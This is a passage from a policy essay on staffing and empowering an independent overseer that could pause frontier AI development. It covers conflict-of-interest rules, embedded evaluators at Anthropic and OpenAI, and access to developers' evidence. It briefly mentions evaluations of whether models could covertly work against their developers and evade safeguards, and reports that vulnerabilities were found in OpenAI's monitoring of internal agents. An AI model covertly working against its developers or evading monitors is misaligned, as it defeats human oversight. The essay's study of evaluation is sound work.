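Elected leaders could keep the power to overrule the overseer but not to dismiss its members. In Britain, the Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but it has to put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government used this power in its first 25 years. A government that wanted to end an AI pause early could similarly be required to publish its reasons and win a vote within a month. The overseer's members would keep their jobs and their finding would stand, so voters could hold the government responsible if its decision turned out to be wrong.

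## Writing the conflict-of-interest rules

Even members whom nobody can dismiss may have private reasons to favour a developer. A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could sway a member's judgement, whether or not it does. These ties are common in AI because most people with a good understanding of frontier models gained it at the companies that build them. Many still hold shares in a former employer, and others would like a job at one of these companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports the industry's response that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. An overseer would struggle to understand the evidence if it rejected all of these people, but accepting them all would make it hard to convince anyone else of its findings.

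### What each rule misses

Most overseers combine several of these tools:

| Tool | What it does | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keeps anyone with a listed tie off the body | Ties that nobody thought to list |
| Divestment | Makes members sell their shares | Loyalty to old colleagues, and hopes of a job |
| Recusal | Makes a member withdraw from a case | Informal influence on the colleagues who still vote |
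| Disclosure | Tells the public about a tie | The bias itself, since the member still votes |
| Waiver | Lets a conflicted expert take part, for stated reasons | Poor judgement by an official who needs the seat filled |
| Cooling-off period | Requires a gap between working for a developer and overseeing it, or the reverse | Friendships and plans that outlast the gap |

Disclosure is popular because nobody has to give up a seat, but it can make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and about $24 if the guessers knew of this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but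 not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The effect may be weaker among professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect, but publishing a list of ties is no substitute for removing the worst ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the hope of a job affects officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, mainly law firms filing for clients. But in a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later moved to private law firms had mostly been tougher in court, perhaps to show their skill to firms that defend companies and want good litigators. Neither study closely matches AI, because an evaluator would more likely go to work for the developer under review, which gains directly from a lenient finding.

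### Financial ties on drug advisory committees

The FDA has long faced the same shortage of experts without industry ties. It asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve a drug, and the leading specialists in a disease have often consulted for the companies that make drugs for it. Before a meeting, members must report their own financial interests and those of their spouses, minor children and employers. FDA staff check whether any of these interests involve the drug under review or its competitors. A member with a disqualifying interest can't take part unless the agency grants a waiver, which requires a written finding that the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict.

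In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers, but it dropped the cap in 2012 after complaints that the committees had become hard to fill. The agency that wants a full committee also decides who gets a waiver, which is a weakness in the procedure.

Early evidence suggested that financial ties did little harm. A 2006 *JAMA* paper by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. About 28% of the participating members and consultants disclosed a conflict, and only 1% recused themselves. Excluding the conflicted voters would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it would never have changed which side won.

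In February 2005, an FDA committee of 32 considered three painkillers that increased the risk of heart attacks. It voted 17 to 13 to keep one of them, Bextra, on the market, and 17 to 15 to let another, Vioxx, return. *The New York Times* then reported that ten of the voters had ties to the manufacturers and had voted nine to one for each drug. Without their votes, the committee would have opposed Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8. The committee could only advise, and in April the FDA asked for Bextra's withdrawal anyway. If a committee with binding authority over AI had voted this way, the members with ties to the companies would have decided the outcome.

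The health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Pham-Kanter explained some of the mixed evidence by separating kinds of financial tie that earlier work had tended to lump together. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was about 63% for members with ties only to that company, and about 84% for members who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

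These are correlations, and companies probably invite people who already like their products onto their advisory boards. A designer can still act on the correlations without knowing their cause, because a member who always liked the company's products is also a poor choice to judge them.

The finding about ties to several firms is less reassuring for AI. When the FDA approves a drug, its maker often gains at its competitors' expense, so a specialist who works for all of them has no clear favourite. Ties to several AI developers might balance out in the same way if the overseer were deciding whether to pause just one, but if the pause covered the whole industry, every tie would give the member a reason to vote no.

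Rules that cover only ties held on the day of the vote miss payments that come later. In 2018 *Science* examined 107 doctors who had voted on drug review committees and found that 40 of them later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs their panels had endorsed, or from competitors. Much of this money was for research, and there is no evidence that anyone promised it before the vote. But a member who has seen colleagues receive such money may expect the same, and that expectation can influence a vote even without a promise.

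### The secret flu committee

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide whether a new strain of flu had become a pandemic, a decision much like a pause judgement. A committee of outside experts advised WHO's director-general, who declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration triggered some governments' contracts to buy vaccine, so it was worth a great deal to the manufacturers. WHO named the committee's chairman but withheld the other members' names, saying that it wanted to protect them from outside pressure.

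The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu had taken money from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which both sold flu drugs. The experts had declared these payments in other publications, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. The guidance was five years older than the secret committee, but while the committee's members remained unnamed, nobody could rule out that they had taken similar payments.

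WHO published the names and declared interests in August 2010, when it announced the end of the pandemic. A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for lacking a sufficiently open and systematic way to handle its advisers' conflicts. It also concluded that withholding the names had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. WHO's director-general had also convened the review, so it was unlikely to satisfy people who already distrusted her.

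An AI overseer could easily end up in the same position. If it called a pause and no disaster followed, investors would look for a hidden motive, and keeping the membership secret would encourage speculation. WHO's worry about pressure on its advisers was reasonable, but an overseer can address such pressure by publishing a log of everyone who contacts its members about a case. It should publish the members' names and interests before the first case, while nobody knows which company the information will embarrass.

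### Rules for AI evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed set of rules for people who assess AI companies. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two of the organisations that would have to follow the rules. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit and would have to disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares but would have to disclose them. Audit firms would keep assessment separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers.

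Brundage and colleagues support cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long gap would exclude too many people, they would let someone who had recently left a developer do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. They admit that a lead auditor might then act as a front for a subcontractor who did all the work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

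A signature will not help much if the subcontractor with the shares designs the test the finding depends on. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That standard is simpler, and it is the better rule for anyone whose work could change the result. The usual objection is that former employees of private companies can't easily sell their shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so at least its former staff should find it easier to sell once any restrictions expire.

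The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. It requires that payment not depend on the results, that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several gaps in the standard's clauses.

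The worst gap in AEF-1 concerns employment. Its question about simultaneous employment covers anyone on the evaluation who also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not people who left last month or are discussing a job. While METR was preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to that question was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, and Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures. An AI overseer should copy the long-standing rule in American criminal law that bars federal officials from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job.

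Journals also consider older interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman argues that, by that standard, METR should have listed a researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI.

AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the assessor. It does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, though it does require disclosure of a competitor's stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and an investor with a small stake may have no say. But a pause at OpenAI would help Anthropic, so OpenAI could reasonably object if Goodfire made a finding against it. American heart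 specialists have a sensible rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines: a member with ties to a competing product's maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

AEF-1 describes its requirements as *minimum* operating conditions, so evaluators are free to do more, and some do. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, including junior staff, but its published norms don't mention friends, relatives or prospective employers. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. That covers more kinds of tie than Apollo's rule, but METR itself decides what mitigation is possible. This is tolerable for a research group whose readers can ignore it, but an overseer that can halt a company's work needs someone else to decide which of its conflicts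 can be mitigated.

### Friends, offices and beliefs

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. The essay's strongest evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers should have no such history with the client's managers either. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

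Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

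Gyges overstates how strict accounting rules are. The American rules on auditor independence list spouses, partners, parents, children and siblings. Friends, former partners and old housemates count only under a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's objectivity. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison of METR to a banking supervisor a malicious lie, but doesn't establish malice. The public knows about METR's social ties largely because METR disclosed them, which it had no need to do if it was trying to please Anthropic.

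Still, Gyges is right that these ties matter. Yuyan Guan and colleagues found in 2016 that Chinese companies were more likely to get a favourable audit opinion if the auditor had attended the same university as one of their executives. Some employees of AI developers say that their friends and colleagues distort their judgement far more than their shares do. People are poor judges of their own biases, but if these employees are even roughly right, rules that cover only money miss the larger problem.

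Experts with ties to a developer are also the most likely to notice that it has run a test badly, so excluding them all would reduce bias but leave the overseer less able to catch such mistakes. An overseer can instead limit the effects of familiarity by pairing an evaluator who knows the developer well with one from another field, rotating both after a year or two, and having its own premises. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which adds to their familiarity with the developer. Staff who need to work in a developer's offices to see the evidence should at least report to people who work elsewhere.

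Beliefs are harder to regulate. Curi notes that critics have singled out people at METR for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Many engineers who have spent years at AI developers believe just as sincerely that these fears are exaggerated. Anyone who knows the subject has an opinion about it, so a rule against having opinions would leave only people who don't know the subject.

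American law disqualifies adjudicators for prejudging a case, but not for holding general views on its subject. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission should have stayed out of a case because, while it was pending, he had given a speech that appeared to prejudge it. By analogy, an AI researcher who has written that development is too fast could still judge whether a model meets a trigger, unless they had already announced that it does. The appointing body should also choose members who disagree about the danger, since no recusal rule can correct a belief that all five share.

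### How much a tie is worth

A rule that treats every financial tie alike will exclude people over trivial sums. If a member holds $1 million of shares in one developer and the price falls by 15% after the overseer orders a pause, the member loses $150,000. The loss would be $12,000 if the same $1 million were in a fund with 8% of its assets in that developer's shares, because the member's stake would be $80,000.

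American ethics rules make a similar distinction. A federal official may work on a case that affects a listed company while owning up to $15,000 of its shares, and would lose $2,250 if those shares fell by 15%. Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their size, because almost everyone with savings has one. The member with the fund could therefore vote, despite an indirect stake more than five times the limit for direct holdings. A pause might also reduce the value of chip makers and cloud companies. If those made up another 30% of the fund and fell by 10%, the member would lose a further $30,000.

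A member's job prospects could easily be worth more than either holding. If the overseer pays $400,000 a year and a developer would pay $1.4 million, a three-year job with the developer is worth an extra $3 million. If voting for a pause lowered a member's chance of getting that job by ten percentage points, the vote would cost the member $300,000 on average. That is twice the loss on the shares, and a rule on shareholdings would not cover it. Raising members' pay would narrow the gap, but a public body is unlikely to close it, so the overseer needs a firm rule about later employment.

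### A model set of rules

The strictest rules should apply to the few people who vote, with lighter ones for the many who run the tests:

- Voting members and their spouses or partners hold no direct shares or options in any frontier developer. Anyone who cannot sell waits to join until they can. Members may keep broad funds but declare them.
- Nobody votes within two years of working for a developer, or on a case about a former employer within four.
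- A member who discusses a job with a developer reports it at once and withdraws from all pending cases. Members may not work for any developer for two years after they leave, and the overseer pays them half their salary for that time.
- Members declare close friendships, shared homes, past relationships and relatives' jobs or large shareholdings at developers. An ethics officer whom the overseer cannot dismiss decides when these require recusal.
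- Technical staff may come straight from a developer, but they sell their shares in any company they test and spend two years away from their former employer's cases. The ethics officer may waive the two years for a single task and publishes the reasons.
- The overseer publishes each member's interests, leaving out private details that the ethics officer has reviewed, and a false declaration costs the member the seat.

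Recusals can leave a small body unable to act. If lifting a pause takes four votes out of five, two recusals make that impossible, however safe the model has become. The overseer therefore needs several alternates who meet the same conditions as its members, and should choose among them by lot so that nobody can pick a replacement based on the replacement's views.

The half salary would cost little. With five members on staggered ten-year terms, one leaves every two years. Each would receive the half salary for two years, so the overseer would pay only one former member at a time. At $200,000 a year, that is 0.1% of a $200 million budget.

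Losing qualified candidates would be a bigger problem. Suppose that 200 people in the world could judge the evidence competently: 90 work for a developer now, 30 left one within the past two years, 40 left earlier and 40 have never worked for one. Under the rules, only the last two groups, 80 people in all, would be eligible to vote. If half of them refused to sell their shares or to forgo developer jobs for two years after serving, 40 would remain, or eight for each seat. If former employees were banned for life and people refused at the same rate, about 20 would remain, none with experience inside a developer.

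Forty people would be enough for a five-member panel and its alternates but not for a technical staff of 100. The lighter rules for staff would let the overseer hire the 30 who left recently, and any of the 90 current employees as soon as they resign. It would still have to train many of its own testers, probably recruiting them from security firms and universities. It should expect to lose some to developers once they are good at the work.

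## Securing access to the developers' private information

Rules about owning shares in a developer or working for it won't help an overseer that gets all its evidence from that developer. Five experts with no ties to the industry and a secure budget could weigh the evidence honestly and still misjudge a pause trigger if the company showed them only its reassuring results.

Even a fairly open company may leave out something important. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that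 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version of the report would have had little reason to suspect this. Anthropic deserves credit for sharing the private version, but it could have refused.

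### What a pause judgement needs

An overseer needs five kinds of evidence from a developer:

- **Unreleased models**, at several stages of training, with the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).
- **Training and compute records**, which show how large each run is, what behaviour the training rewards, and whether the company has other runs under way.
- **Internal test results**, including those from tests that the company repeated or abandoned.
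- **Incident logs**, including near misses and the company's reasons for grading each incident as it did.
- **Staff interviews**, in private, because employees know which figures their colleagues distrust and what never reached the files.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model during that time. The argument is sound, although Apollo sells evaluations and so gains if companies accept it.

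The overseer needs to see the abandoned tests because scores vary from run to run. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of getting a reassuring score on some test. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance that the overseer sees a reassuring score rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even though the reported score is accurate.

Developers can supply much of this evidence when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. An overseer of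 pauses should do the same, since the model that meets a trigger may be one the company never meant to release. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could have stayed out.

### Bank examiners and deference

American bank examiners have the kind of access an AI overseer would want. Teams of them work permanently inside the largest banks, the law entitles them to see the banks' records, and obstructing them is a crime. They still failed to stop the practices that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

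In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and concluded that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. Examiners depended on bank staff to find and explain information, and bankers gave it more readily to examiners they got on with. One interviewee said that within three weeks of starting the job, "I saw the capture set in". Examiners also hesitated to disagree with their own superiors, who liked consensus, so strong findings grew weaker as they moved up the hierarchy.

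The New York Fed responded by hiring more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She sued, alleging that her superiors had demanded she change this finding and that she was dismissed for refusing.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, the senior Fed examiner at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". According to ProPublica, the Fed team then did little to challenge the deal.

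The New York Fed flatly denied the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra only for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. A federal judge threw out the lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right, because the whistleblower protection statute required a breach of a law or regulation, and the guidance Segarra accused Goldman of breaching was neither.

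The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute, and a supervisor may reasonably overrule a new examiner. Beim's findings are better evidence of deference because the Fed itself commissioned them two years before it hired Segarra. An AI overseer could limit deference by keeping each examiner's original finding on file. Superiors could overrule the finding in writing but could not make the examiner rewrite it.

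### Nuclear inspectors and managed access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that would often prefer to keep it out. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring stocks, sealing containers and installing cameras.

Inspections in Iraq showed the weakness of relying on declarations. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War in 1991 they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site.

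In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. To protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, a country can ask for managed access, which might mean covering a control panel or keeping inspectors away from one machine. But the restrictions must still let the inspectors do what they need to establish that no undeclared nuclear activity is taking place. This is a good rule for AI because a developer could keep the details of a training method private but would still have to let the overseer find out what it needs to know.

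Countries can still refuse access. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using its right under the safeguards agreement to object to individuals. The IAEA can report a refusal to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a country to let inspectors in.

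A national AI overseer would be better placed to get access, because a government can enforce its laws against a company. The overseer could also make refusal pointless by requiring any developer that denied access to a model to pause work on it until the overseer had seen it.

The agency's accounting method might work for computing power too. Inspectors take the opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. Any difference is material unaccounted for. An AI overseer could compare what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. In 30 days they would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company declares 6 × 10²⁵ for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for serving customers, about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations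 are unaccounted for. That exceeds the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic's proposed federal rules would begin to apply to a model.

The missing operations might have an innocent explanation, such as many small experiments. The estimate also depends heavily on the 40% figure. To be sure of noticing 10²⁵ missing operations, the overseer would have to know the true figure to within about four percentage points. It would need the chips' usage logs and, ideally, records from cloud companies and chip makers to check them against.

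### Aircraft certification by Boeing's own staff

An overseer that lacks the staff to examine everything may ask the developer's employees to do some of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated certification tasks to employees of aircraft makers, as the law allows. These employees stay on the company's payroll while acting on the FAA's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor led a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but that key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators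 had reported in 2019 that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments and never assessed the complete system.

An investigation by the Democratic majority of the House transport committee blamed Boeing more directly. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this test, but the FAA did not hear about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

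In January 2020, a separate expert committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation as generally effective and recommended improving it. The FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace every company specialist. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and anyone who interferes with the delegated employees can face penalties. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but not removed them, partly because the company still controlled their pay.

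An AI overseer will probably delegate too. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold, without any of the safeguards that Congress gave the FAA's delegates. If an overseer has to use a developer's engineers, it should choose them, have them report to it directly and repeat some of their tests itself. It should also judge the whole system itself, which nobody at the FAA did for MCAS.

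### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

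Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with Accenture, which it pays. Both get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the resident examiners at big banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and there are many more of them than METR has staff. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone, and they still failed to prevent a trading loss of about $6 billion. Gyges objected in September that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of this objection. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and no federal law would stop the company from withdrawing it.

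METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research shows what such access can achieve and who sets its limits. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. An outsider could not have made these estimates with any confidence from public data.

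However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the decision was unfortunate, because a company that promises to let safety catch up with capability should be able to show where its computing power goes.

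METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator can be aware of this without any company making a threat.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited:

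| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
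| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will see at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is more independent than OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the organisation under review.

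Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI chose four credible partners without being forced to choose any, but still fell short of its pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The purchase would have made an outside assessor part of the company it was assessing.

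The pilots are reasonable as research projects. An assessor with six weeks and a precise question may learn more than one with a laptop and no plan. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. But a pause trigger might be met in a model or training run outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also end the scrutiny without expelling anyone, by letting short agreements expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

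Assessors also need to return to see whether a company has fixed the problems they found. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### A legal right to see the evidence

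In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI plans, well before it got a desk at Anthropic, METR recommended preparing to legally require that developers report training runs above a certain scale and submit to external oversight. By late 2026, no federal law required developers to admit outside evaluators.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if they need it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission appointed the evaluators who now need a developer's permission, they would have legal backing. However, the Act mainly covers models on the European market,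 so it may not apply to a model that an American company is still training or uses only internally.

Even legislators can be refused access. On 27 November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. In its reply, White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The worry about competitors is legitimate, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but an overseer that received the same answer couldn't do its job.

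A law could give the overseer the right to see the five kinds of evidence listed above and to visit at short notice. Developers could ask that the overseer get only managed access to particularly sensitive details, such as a new training method. If the two sides disagreed, a judge with a security clearance would rule within days, and the developer could not expand or deploy the model in the meantime.

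### Employees as a source

Documents show an overseer only what someone wrote down. Employees can tell the overseer that a test was badly designed or that managers ignored a warning, but many will keep quiet if they might lose their jobs for speaking up. METR's 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

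California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't cover most other employees, and it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees may safely report.

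A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission matters. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

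The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

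OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared or which policies they had broken.

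Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, even with good intentions, and a company that admits evaluators still has secrets to protect. But other employees now have to guess which conversations with METR could get them fired. Their safest choice is to say very little, which hurts the evaluator whatever OpenAI's motives were.

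OpenAI's terms for Apollo add another obstacle. According to Apollo's public summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing gossip or mistakes, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But OpenAI may have to confirm an employee's criticism of the company before the public can hear it.

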